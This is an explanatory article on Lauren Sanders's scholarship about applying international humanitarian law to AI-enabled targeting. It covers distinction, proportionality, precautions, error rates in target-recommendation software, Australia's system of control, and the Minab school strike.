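# Lauren Sanders on applying international humanitarian law to AI-enabled targeting

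## Who is Lauren Sanders, and what law governs an attack that AI helps to plan?

Lauren Sanders is an Australian legal scholar and army legal officer who writes about how international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to weapons and software that use artificial intelligence, and what it requires of the people who build, buy and use them. IHL, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs whom and what the parties to a war may attack, with which weapons, and with how much care for civilians. States negotiated its main rules on attacks in the 1970s, when people did all the planning. Armed forces now use software to sort surveillance data, suggest targets and estimate the harm a strike would do, and some weapons can pick out and strike a target with no further human action.

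Sanders came to the subject through military work. According to the University of Queensland's profile page, *Dr Lauren Sanders*, she spent twenty years as a signals (military communications) officer and legal officer in the Australian Army, with service in Iraq, Afghanistan and East Timor. She received the Conspicuous Service Cross for her work as Command Legal Officer in Special Operations Command. Her doctorate was on universal jurisdiction, the power of a state's courts to try certain grave crimes wherever they were committed. She is also a reservist on the principal writing team for the Australian military's Law of Armed Conflict Manual.

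Lauren Sanders's Queensland profile still lists her older post of senior research fellow. The ANU National Security College's *Associate Professor Lauren Sanders CSC* lists her newer roles as adjunct associate professor at Queensland, director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, and teacher of civil-military relations at the college. She also holds a research fellowship on accountability in the conduct of hostilities, according to the Asia-Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Dr. Lauren Sanders*. In 2026 the Australian Army Research Centre's *Foreword* to the Australian Army Journal welcomed Colonel Sanders to the journal's advisory board. Her essays on military AI include a note that the views are her own and not those of the Australian government.

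Lauren Sanders edits and produces the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security's podcast, *Law and the Future of War*, with Simon McKenzie. The University of Queensland's law school published it until July 2024. She is usually the interviewer, but in *Precautions in attack and coalition operations in Mosul* she is the guest and discusses when a measure to spare civilians counts as feasible. In another episode she interviews Hitoshi Nasu of the Lieber Institute at West Point, who argues that AI could help people make targeting decisions.

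Sanders's writing on military AI began with autonomous weapons. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), she and Damian Copeland, then a fellow army legal officer, proposed six questions for a state to work through before it fields such a weapon. Their *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021) surveys the legal standards for autonomous weapons and how responsibility might fall on states, commanders and manufacturers. The University of Queensland's list of her works includes a 2022 journal article on weapons reviews, with Copeland and Rain Liivoja, and a 2023 conference paper with Pamela Davern and Matt Montazzoli, "AI and acronyms to reduce cognitive bias and civilian harm". Of the titles on the list, the conference paper's is the closest to the subject of software that advises people.

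In 2024 she widened the subject to military AI in general. She wrote a book chapter with Shannon Cooper and Copeland on reducing its risks, and workshop reports with other colleagues on responsibility and on assurance. In *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, Sanders (2024) assessed Australia's "system of control", the idea that human control of a weapon is spread over many stages of its life. She mentioned advisory software only briefly, observing that orders to troops will have to specify which AI tools they may rely on at which stages of targeting. She also noted that Australia had not yet published its principles for military AI. The Australian Department of Defence has since done so in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which cover AI for "warfighting and enabling functions" and so include advisory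 tools as well as weapons.

Several of her co-authors have examined decision support in more depth than she has. Renato Wolf, also of the University of Queensland, wrote a 2025 article on it. Another co-author, Zena Assaad, wrote about it with Adam Hepworth for an Australian Army Journal collection called *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which Assaad edited with Dorsey and Renic. Sanders did not contribute to the collection. Her best-documented arguments therefore concern autonomous weapons or military AI in general, and applying them to a program that recommends targets extends them beyond those subjects.

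### The three rules

The most important treaty here is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that regulates wars between states. Australia is a party to it, but the United States and Israel are not. Customary law has much the same core rules, however, and binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. For example, Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, treats the duty to verify targets as customary law.

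Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities and military objectives. Article 48 sets out this basic rule. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the Red Cross commentary describes it as the foundation of the codified laws of war. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A house can meet this test while a mortar crew fires from it and no longer meet it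 a week later.

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) applies a similar rule to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume that it is not. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt, which makes the rules awkward to apply with software that expresses its findings as probabilities.

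Even if a target passes all of these tests, proportionality bans attacks that planners expect to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This wording appears in three provisions. Article 51(5)(b) classes such attacks as indiscriminate, Article 57(2)(a)(iii) obliges planners to refrain from launching them, and Article 57(2)(b) covers calling off an attack already planned or under way. Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, the lawfulness of an attack depends on what was foreseeable beforehand, not on the death toll alone. Sanders stresses that the calculation is neither mathematical nor linear, because the value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the state of the battle.

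States have also interpreted the rule for themselves. The Australian Delegation's *International Humanitarian Law and Targeting* (2002), a working paper for a United Nations weapons meeting, explains that Australia measures military advantage across the attack as a whole and judges commanders on the information available to them when they decide. The same paper calls it "probably undecided" whether planners must count the risk that a weapon malfunctions or a person errs. That question was minor in 2002, but it becomes more important if a planner knows that a recognition program mistakes civilians for fighters at a measurable rate.

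The third rule, precautions in attack, is in Article 57, which requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so the duty is demanding but not absolute. It applies to the person who fires and also to planners who may have worked on the target weeks earlier.

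### From target list to strike

The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2009) defines targeting as analysing an adversary's critical vulnerabilities and matching lethal or non-lethal responses to them. Militaries do this in a repeating cycle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense American, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases: setting the goals, developing targets and choosing the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. The phases overlap, and work can return to an earlier one. Militaries use force only in the third phase, but the decision to use it may originate in the first.

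The Australian military fits the law into this cycle with a six-step process. The attacker locates and observes the target and its surroundings, assesses whether the target is a lawful military objective, takes feasible precautions, and weighs the remaining civilian harm against the expected advantage. The attacker then fires, monitors the situation, and calls off the attack if an earlier assessment no longer holds. Sanders cites this process in her 2024 essay and refers readers to Ian Henderson, an air force legal officer whose book on the law of targeting also describes how to assess legal responsibility when many people share a decision.

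Suppose a commander suspects that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds rockets. Analysts first watch the building and the surrounding streets, and the duty to verify begins at this step. In Australian practice in 2002, a legal officer prepared a profile of the area covering its population centres, schools, hospitals and dangerous installations such as dams and fuel stores. Software can now do much of this watching. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that detects civilians in the area, including those only passing through, and lets a targeting officer confirm or reject each detection before it enters the check on civilian harm.

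At the second step, the rule of distinction requires the attacker to ask whether there are rockets in the warehouse and whether destroying it now would bring a definite advantage. If doubt remains about a building that normally serves civilian purposes, the presumption in Article 52(3) applies. A program might compare truck movements with those at known depots and report a likely match. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of such software into stages of legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and argues that the duty to verify applies at each.

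If the warehouse qualifies, planners look for ways to reduce the danger to the town, such as a smaller warhead, a strike at night or a warning. Software can help by modelling blast effects or predicting when the street will be empty. Planners apply the proportionality rule only after this step, because the harm they weigh should be what is left once they have taken every feasible precaution. A program can estimate likely casualties, but planners must weigh these against what destroying the rockets would contribute to this campaign, which depends on the commander's plans and on what the enemy can do without them.

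Whoever then fires must aim at the objective that passed the earlier steps. The sixth step includes the duty to cancel or suspend the attack. If a bus stops outside the warehouse, an alert from software monitoring the drone feed could allow the crew to abort, provided that someone has the authority and enough time to act on it.

Every step of targeting depends on intelligence. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss identifies three decisions that rely on it: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions would be effective. The target file that a legal adviser reads is the product of earlier choices about what to collect and what to flag. When software makes some of those choices, it affects the legal assessment before any lawyer opens the file.

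### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system gives people information or recommendations but does not apply force itself. Blanchard and Bruun sort its outputs into description (flagging a vehicle), prediction (forecasting where troops will move) and prescription (recommending an action). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Which systems belong in the category is still disputed, and Tan (2026) proposes updating the American definitions for that reason in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

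In principle, autonomous weapons are clearly different from decision-support systems. They are used in the phase when a force carries out its mission, whereas decision support can be used in any phase. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it may attack at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the farmer is harmed only if people act on it. The legal concern with autonomous weapons is therefore whether users can foresee and control what they do, while the concern with decision support is that users will rely on it too much. In both cases, the duties fall on people and states because machines, as Sanders and Copeland put it, are not legal entities subject to IHL.

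That human safeguard depends on the officer having enough time to check a recommendation, access to the original footage and the authority to refuse. An officer who has a few seconds and sees only the program's conclusion can do little more than agree with it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the human into a passive approver. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, an article in International Law Studies, goes further, arguing that software that identifies and nominates targets may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. When that happens, the officer formally performs the second of the six steps but adds no verification, so the program has in effect selected the target and the person has only released the weapon.

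Militaries already work at speeds that make this a practical problem. The American Maven Smart System reportedly allowed very fast operations in the Iran campaign of early 2026, and Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* notes the resulting debate over whether people can still supervise effectively. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the speed and scale of AI-planned attacks can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, says that published Australian doctrine does not yet contain a standard for a commander who has under 90 seconds to act on an AI recommendation.

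Autonomous weapons are also hard to separate from tools that only recommend targets. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that even an autonomous weapon does not select targets entirely on its own, because operational and legal criteria progressively narrow the options. Sari would define these systems by how the operator and machine divide the work, and holds that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object selected for attack. On that view, an autonomous weapon limited to one type of radar on an empty stretch of coast may leave its operator with more real choice than a recommendation tool leaves an officer who must get through a long list of targets before the next list arrives. Sanders and Copeland's arguments about machines that take over human judgments extend best to that officer, whose approval has become a formality, and less well to an analyst who has the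 time and evidence to disagree.

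## How do distinction, proportionality and precautions apply when software does part of the assessment?

When software gives advice, people keep the legal duties, and they can carry them out only if they know which parts of the assessment the software does and how often it gets them wrong. In their 2021 essay on autonomous weapons, Sanders and Copeland propose a way to find this out. A state identifies which of the machine's functions engage a duty under IHL. For each one, it sets a standard of compliance, has the designers build criteria for that standard into the machine, and tests the machine against it for the environment in which troops expect to fight. This is part of the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires before a state uses a new weapon. A weapon that passes may still be unlawful to use in a particular place, so the state must also set standards for each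 setting.

Sanders and Copeland wrote about weapons, but the method extends easily to software that only advises. In the warehouse example, a program that matches truck movements with those at known rocket depots is relevant to distinction, one that counts people in the street to proportionality, and one that predicts when the street will be empty to precautions. A single accuracy figure for the whole package would be of little use, because a count that is off by two people may not change the decision, while a false match causes a civilian building to be treated as a target.

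Sanders and Copeland leave open how well the machine must perform. IHL holds people to a standard of reasonableness, and they accept that a state may demand more of a machine, for reasons of law or policy. For a weapon that distinguishes civilians from fighters, they say the state must have decided that the weapon has to meet at least the standard of reasonable belief expected of a human. But they also call a higher standard "fraught", and doubt that anyone can establish even that a machine performs as well as a human, because war is too varied and uncertain for a fair comparison.

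Arguably, the machine should only have to match a careful soldier, because civilians would be no worse off and a stricter rule could keep a safer tool out of service. But a flaw in a program recurs wherever troops use it, while a soldier's mistake usually ends with one engagement. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, object to comparing machines with soldiers at all, because people and software produce the outcome together. They seem to be right about decision support. A useful test would compare officers using the tool, at the speed they will work in the field, with the same officers working without it.

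### Distinction

Sanders and Copeland take their example of a distinction standard from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial of the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. The judges of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) named clothing, activity, age and sex among the factors that may help to show whether someone is a civilian. Sanders and Copeland, who write "gender" instead of "sex", also mention movement, shape, colour and speed as signs for identifying objects. They then imagine a weapon that can recognise such signs.

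They describe the tribunal as applying a "reasonable military commander" standard to proportionality, but the judges actually wrote "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", who makes reasonable use of the available information. The tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), has the same phrase. For distinction, the judges used a separate test, under which nobody may attack a person if it is not reasonable, in the circumstances and on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

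In most cases the difference in wording would not change the result, since the person in the perpetrator's position is usually a commander, but it could matter when software is involved. "Well-informed" draws attention to what the officer knew or could have looked up, including the tool's error rate. Under a standard built around commanders, their habits could more easily come to count as reasonable, and those habits may include trusting the tool.

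Wolf separates the features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from "proxy features" that tend to go with them. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the enemy's forces and the uniform is very good evidence that they do. Among the Galić signs, clothing, age and sex are also proxies. Activity can itself make someone a lawful target, but the software has to be able to recognise what the person is doing.

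Where fighters wear no uniform, a program can combine many weak signs that someone is a fighter into a score. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows ten such signs has a 90% chance of being a target, while someone who shows nine might have an 80% or 75% chance, depending on which sign is missing. Wolf's real example is Lavender, a program that, according to a disputed report in +972 Magazine, rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on signs such as frequent changes of phone. Changing phones is not a hostile act, and it is evidence only to the extent that it distinguishes fighters from other people, which can vary from town to town.

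Sanders and Copeland expect the standard for telling lawful from unlawful targets to be higher in a complex urban setting than in a remote, uninhabited one. In a city, the software has to assess many more people who resemble fighters in some respect, and a mistake is much more likely to kill a civilian.

Biometric identification software compares a face, fingerprint or iris with stored records to establish who someone is. Sanders and Penny Saultry wrote about it in "Biometrics and new and emerging technologies", a 2024 article for the Military Law and the Law of War Review. According to the University of Queensland's list of Sanders's works, the article is about future challenges in using biometric data in military operations.

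On distinction, the Lieber Institute's *Biometrics and International Humanitarian Law* explains that the less reliable a biometric technique is in the circumstances, the harder it is to overcome the rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. It adds that this rule does not appear to be customary law and would therefore bind only the parties to Additional Protocol I. Another Lieber Institute essay, on disability, challenges the idea that body measurements are objective, because designers build assumptions about bodies into equipment such as hand scanners, and people who do not fit those assumptions may face more errors.

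Even a perfect match shows only that the person in view is the person on file. If analysts wrongly listed a shopkeeper as a fighter, better face recognition makes it more likely that the shopkeeper will be killed. Wolf notes that soldiers who meet someone on the battlefield normally need either to decide whether the person is a fighter or to identify a named individual. Software that compiles a list and then looks for the people on it must do both, and either step can go wrong.

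### What an error rate means for verification

The following hypothetical example does not come from any of these writers. A city has 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. A tool flags 90% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians. Its maker could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but only 900 of the 10,800 people it flags are fighters. The table compares this result with those of a better tool in the same city and of the original tool at a military base with 900 fighters and 100 civilians.

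| Setting | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, tool flags 10% of civilians | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| City, tool flags 1% of civilians | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| Base, tool flags 10% of civilians | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |

Civilians in the city outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so most flags there are wrong even though the tool wrongly flags only a small share of civilians. The same tool does well at the base, where nearly everyone is a fighter. This is a statistical reason for Sanders and Copeland's view that standards must vary with the environment. It also means that a test at a base is of very little use in judging how far to trust a flag in a city.

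Wolf uses the phrase "rate of false positives" in two senses. Wolf defines it as the share of non-targets that the method wrongly classifies as targets, which is 10% for the original tool in the city. But in some examples Wolf uses it for the share of flagged people who are not targets, which here is almost 92%. A tool could therefore meet a contract's 10% limit on false positives in the first sense and still produce a list on which eleven of every twelve people are civilians. A legal adviser needs the second figure, calculated for the place where the force will use the tool.

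With odds like these, a flag alone cannot justify an attack. Under the doubt rule, the flagged person still counts as a civilian, and the flag is at most a reason for analysts to look more closely. Their review has to be very accurate, because even if they reject nine in ten of the original tool's wrong flags and keep all the correct ones, 990 civilians remain on the list with 900 fighters. If they do equally well with the better tool, 99 civilians remain, and about 90% of the people on the list are fighters.

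What reviewers check matters as much as how carefully they check it. Wolf distinguishes a plausibility check, in which a person reviews some of the data the software has already used, from a check on a feature the software has not used. According to the Lavender report, operators made only one check of the second kind, confirming that the target was male. Suppose all the fighters in the hypothetical city are men and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women. The check would remove 4,950 civilians and leave another 4,950, and only 15% of the remaining flags would be correct.

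Thoroughly reviewing 10,800 flags, at half an hour each, would take 5,400 hours. Commanders can shorten the list by raising the score at which the tool flags someone, but they will then miss more fighters. Wolf gives the example of a threshold at which 99% of those flagged are targets but half of all real targets are missed. Setting the threshold means deciding how much risk civilians should bear, and engineers may make that decision by default if no commander does.

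### Proportionality

In her 2024 essay, Sanders argues that proportionality is not a mathematical calculation. She therefore concludes that if a system cannot adequately assess how the time, the place and the military situation affect a strike's value, the people who program or deploy it may have to install a control that stops it from striking.

Suppose a program estimates that an attack on the warehouse would kill three civilians. On Monday the enemy is about to fire the rockets at a nearby town. By Thursday it has lost its launchers and cannot use the rockets. The estimate is still three deaths, but an attack that was proportionate on Monday may be excessive on Thursday. A program that models only the blast has no information about the launchers, and even one with the latest intelligence would need information about what the commander is trying to achieve.

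A fixed ratio of civilians to soldiers would not solve the problem either. According to the ICTY summary, the judges in Galić found a shelling disproportionate even though half of the victims were soldiers, because excessive civilian harm was clearly foreseeable when the attackers planned the shelling.

Sanders's proposed bar suits autonomous weapons. A state could allow one to attack warships on the open sea, where there may be no civilian harm to weigh, and forbid it to attack them in a port. The bar helps less with decision support, because an officer is there to assess whatever the software cannot. Dorsey (2026) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that in this situation over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgement that a lawful decision needs, even though a person still makes the decision.

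One of Dorsey's examples predates the current software. American forces used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", numbers of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to seek higher approval. The values were never meant as legal limits, but Dorsey argues that they risked anchoring the legal judgement, so that deaths below the cut-off looked acceptable. Dorsey notes that the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. A casualty estimate produced by software could have the same effect. Human Rights Watch likewise warns that civilian protection may gradually weaken as states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment.

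Sanders and Dorsey agree that no formula can determine whether civilian harm is excessive. Sanders worries about a system that cannot assess the context, while Dorsey worries about a person who could assess it but stops doing so. Dorsey relies largely on the history of targeting and on research about how people defer to machines. This evidence makes the risk credible but doesn't show how often it distorts real decisions. The argument doesn't rule out estimates, since a commander without one has to guess how many people are in a building. But planners need to know what an estimate leaves out. Dorsey points out that models of civilian harm often omit secondary explosions, which in a warehouse full of rockets could be the greatest danger to the town.

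### Precautions

The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target lets a state consider military burdens when deciding how far to check, as Wolf explains, though such burdens cannot excuse a deliberate attack on a civilian object. On Wolf's reading, a check is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when its benefit to civilians outweighs the time and staff it requires and the targets missed because of it. A check that halves the number of wrong flags justifies a longer delay if two in ten flags are wrong than if one in a hundred is.

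Measuring the error rate is therefore the first precaution, because without it nobody can say how useful any further check would be. A weakness of Wolf's test is that the attacker does the weighing and outsiders will rarely see the figures.

Sanders and Copeland add that, for autonomous weapons, what is reasonable should take account of a person's reliance on a function they would once have performed or controlled. This could excuse an officer who trusted a tool that had passed its legal review, or it could require an officer to understand the tool before relying on it. The rest of their essay supports the second, stricter reading, because they say states must train operators, commanders and legal advisers to understand a system's limitations and to intervene where necessary.

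In the hypothetical city, an officer who has heard only that the tool is "90% accurate" might reasonably believe a flag, but the officials who tested the tool could not, because they know that eleven in twelve flags are wrong. If they do not correct the officer, they are largely responsible for the failure to take precautions.

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Woodcock and Dorsey report at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren.

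The strike on the school reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who said in a documentary that records of Iranian facilities had gone years without review. The agency's rules required a review every three to five years, and analysts had repeatedly warned their superiors. Some had reportedly questioned the school's classification years before the strike.

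AI's role in the Minab school strike has not been established. Chatham House wrote in March that nobody had confirmed whether American forces used it to plan or carry out the strike. JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* reports the argument that American forces probably followed an AI recommendation blindly. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* describes an internal report that attributes the mistake to human error and not to the technology. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reporting that AI systems played a part in the operation, but they note that the US Department of Defense had issued no official statement four and a half months after the strike.

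The University of Queensland's list of Sanders's works includes nothing on the Minab strike. Its latest entry is a 2025 chapter, with Copeland and Philip Sammons, on the legal review of autonomous swarms. Applying her 2021 argument to Minab therefore extends it.

The case shows a gap in testing functions one by one. A program that retrieves buildings from a database and ranks them could pass every test of both functions and still put a school on a target list, because someone classified the site years ago and nobody updated the entry. Sanders and Copeland's examples concern what a machine can recognise. For decision support, the standard also has to cover the data, for instance by blocking any target whose record is older than a set age until an analyst has looked at recent images. Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that the duty to verify must include measures to ensure that the AI system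 is accurate and reliable.

Such a check looks feasible here. The school was a fixed site, and Chatham House cites a Washington Post report that it was on an American target list. The agency had also had years to review its records. Woodcock and Dorsey mention reports of about 5,000 targets struck in 96 hours, or about 52 an hour, which may have left officers no time to examine each file, but the attacker sets that pace.

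It is harder to judge whether relying on the records was reasonable. An officer who saw an entry that looked current and listed the site as military may have acted reasonably. If the former analyst is right, superiors who knew the records were out of date had much less excuse for letting officers rely on them, whether the entry came from an AI system or a paper folder. If AI was involved, investigators would also need to know whether the screen showed the record's age and whether anyone had time to ask about it.

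## Where in the targeting process does Sanders think human judgment belongs?

In her 2024 essay, Sanders argues that people can exercise the control IHL requires at many points in a weapon's life, so the law does not always require someone to intervene at the moment of attack. Decisions made long before an attack therefore matter a lot in her account of human control. The failure to update records that reportedly led to the Minab strike, for example, began years before anyone launched a weapon. People may still have to make some judgments at the moment of attack, and Sanders wants states to decide which ones.

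### The nine stages

Sanders's essay assesses the system of control that Australia presented at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2019. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, Australia submitted its paper on the system alongside a 2018 paper explaining how it reviews new weapons.

Sanders uses a soldier's rifle as an example. Before the soldier fires, the government has directed the military to acquire the rifle, testers have assessed whether it performs as expected, and reviewers have confirmed that its performance meets legal standards. The soldier has learned how to use it and what its limitations are, and orders control when and how the soldier may fire. Pulling the trigger is the last of many decisions, and a mistake in an earlier one can make the shot unlawful even if the soldier is careful.

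Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence*, list the nine stages that Australia devised for weapons, using Australia's names for them. The right-hand column of the table gives illustrative entries that extend the stages to software that recommends targets, such as the program in the warehouse example.

| Stage | What it could mean for software that recommends targets |
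|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | The government decides whether the military may use AI for this purpose |
| 2. Design and development | Engineers make the screen show the age and source of each record |
| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers measure false matches in cities as well as at bases |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The military accepts the software for stated uses and teaches officers its known errors |
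| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Planners decide whether it suits this campaign |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Commanders restrict it to certain areas and types of object |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Officers practise with data from the region where they will serve |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Orders specify who may approve a strike and which checks come first |
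| 9. After-action evaluation | Investigators compare recommendations with what was really at the site |

Sanders describes a sequence that can take decades. White papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies guide what the military acquires, and particular legal standards apply during testing and legal review. Rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and targeting directives then regulate use. Evaluation after an operation provides lessons for all the other stages.

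The stages are also nested, so a limit set at one has to hold at the next. If testers find that the software confuses grain trucks with rocket carriers, someone has to order that the software not be used in farming districts. Sanders expects carrying limits from one stage to the next to be harder with AI than with conventional weapons, and thinks states still need to specify how they will do it.

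### Which judgments a state can delegate

Sanders writes that, with appropriate design choices and controls on deployment, a fully autonomous system could carry out lethal strikes in full compliance with IHL, without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. On this view, people still exercise judgment, but in advance. Cooper, Copeland and Sanders (2024), in their chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, make a similar point about deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. They say that programming legal compliance into it would effectively apply human decisions ahead of time.

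Her conclusion requires a state to first decide which rules of IHL depend so heavily on context that software cannot account for them, and therefore which decisions people must make in real time, with or without help from software. Sanders credits the legal scholar Jeroen van den Boogaard with identifying this as perhaps the more relevant issue. She reports that people from government, universities and the defence industry made the same point at a University of Queensland conference, where they found the system of control a useful starting point that needed much more detail.

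Sanders's essay does not say which judgments belong on the list, apart from her argument about proportionality. The 2024 chapter goes a little further, noting that some rules use words such as "recognise" and "doubt", which seem to describe human thought, and that a state may conclude that people must perform or directly control any function those rules govern. For a building that normally serves civilian purposes, for example, a state could require the weapon to request human input whenever its certainty falls below a threshold.

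A threshold of this kind catches only the doubts that the software registers, and an out-of-date record may raise none.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack poses a further difficulty because it continues after deployment. Sanders recognises this and says a state must assess, among other things, whether the weapon can determine when to abort if other objects appear within the area its warhead would damage. If it cannot, the state would have to use it only at times and in places where such a change is very unlikely, or have a person monitor the attack. Her conclusion is therefore much easier to accept for a weapon that operates for ten minutes over an empty sea than for one that circles a town all day.

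Diplomats usually discuss these questions in terms of "meaningful human control", a contested standard for how much human involvement the use of force requires. Sanders sees the system of control as a way to develop that idea. Cooper, Copeland and Sanders observe that the phrase's imprecision lets it apply broadly but also makes it hard to put into practice.

Human Rights Watch (2024) urged Australia to support making meaningful human control a principle of international law. It argued that weapons without such control cross a dangerous line by effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. Its objections are ethical as well as legal, so Sanders could be right about what IHL permits without answering them.

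Australia has not adopted the standard of meaningful human control. According to The Cove, it was not among the 42 states that endorsed the standard in a joint statement at the United Nations talks in September 2025. The United States instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while Britain and NATO each use their own wording. According to the article, Australia has not chosen between its partners' versions in published doctrine, and in practice its commanders work to whatever standard a partner has built into the targeting tool.

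### The weaknesses Sanders identifies

Sanders thinks the main weaknesses of the system of control come from its strengths. The system largely describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so officials can easily understand it and follow it with few extra resources. But she warns that this also means a military could adopt it in a "facile" way, relabelling existing procedures without examining what autonomy changes.

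It also spreads the assessment of lawfulness across a weapon's whole life. This takes in more of the factors that affect how the weapon behaves, but the people at each stage may assume that legal compliance is someone else's responsibility. Sanders thinks this danger is especially acute with AI because people tend to trust machines too much, though she adds that the same criticism arguably applies to all modern military processes organised this way. She wants states to set out clearly who is responsible for what.

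Sanders also raises the more practical concerns that an operator may not understand a system's limitations when using it in a new situation, and that designers may not have received adequate legal advice. States also have to decide how much legal risk to accept. With a rifle, testers can count how often a bullet hits its target at a certain distance. An autonomous weapon needs separate decisions on whether its sensors identify objects well enough, whether it aborts when it should, and how the risks accepted at each point add up. Sanders calls acceptable legal risk an unexplored area, and she offers no figures.

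### When a person approves the strike

Decision support might seem to avoid the whole dispute because a person approves the strike. Australian officials have stressed this human approval. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas introduces an interview with two of them by describing the military's approach as a turn towards decision aids that augment human judgement rather than replace it.

By Sanders's reasoning, earlier controls can sometimes make human approval at the end unnecessary. Extended to these tools, the same reasoning implies that an officer's approval is not always sufficient either, because it is one control among several and its value depends on the others.

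Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, they challenge the belief that these systems are benign because they merely assist people. They argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight. Their case study is Israel's reported use of the systems since 7 October 2023.

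The facts of the Israeli case are disputed. According to The Cove, the original report on Lavender relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds considering a recommendation. The Israeli military calls the report's figures baseless and describes the systems as aids to human analysis. The case helps show how human approval could become a formality, but it is weaker evidence of how often that happens.

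Human Rights Watch explains in its 2026 briefing that real approval would require training, information, time and suitable procedures. AI can undermine all of these. It encourages automation bias, and it can leave officers unable to question an output because the software's workings are obscure, undocumented, or kept secret by the supplier or the military. Officers then apply the law to a picture of the situation that they cannot test.

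Militaries are still seeking more speed. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a prototype that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025 and said could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The organisation argues that an attacker who creates time pressure by choosing such a tool cannot use that pressure to excuse a failure to take precautions. It wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place.

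Layered controls can answer part of this objection, because earlier controls can protect the final approval. Suppose ten officers need 20 minutes each to check a recommendation properly, so together they can check 30 an hour. At the pace reported for the first days of the Iran war, about 52 targets an hour, they would have less than 12 minutes for each. A targeting directive could cap recommendations at 30 an hour, or testers could discover the problem earlier by running the tool with real officers at the speed the commander wants.

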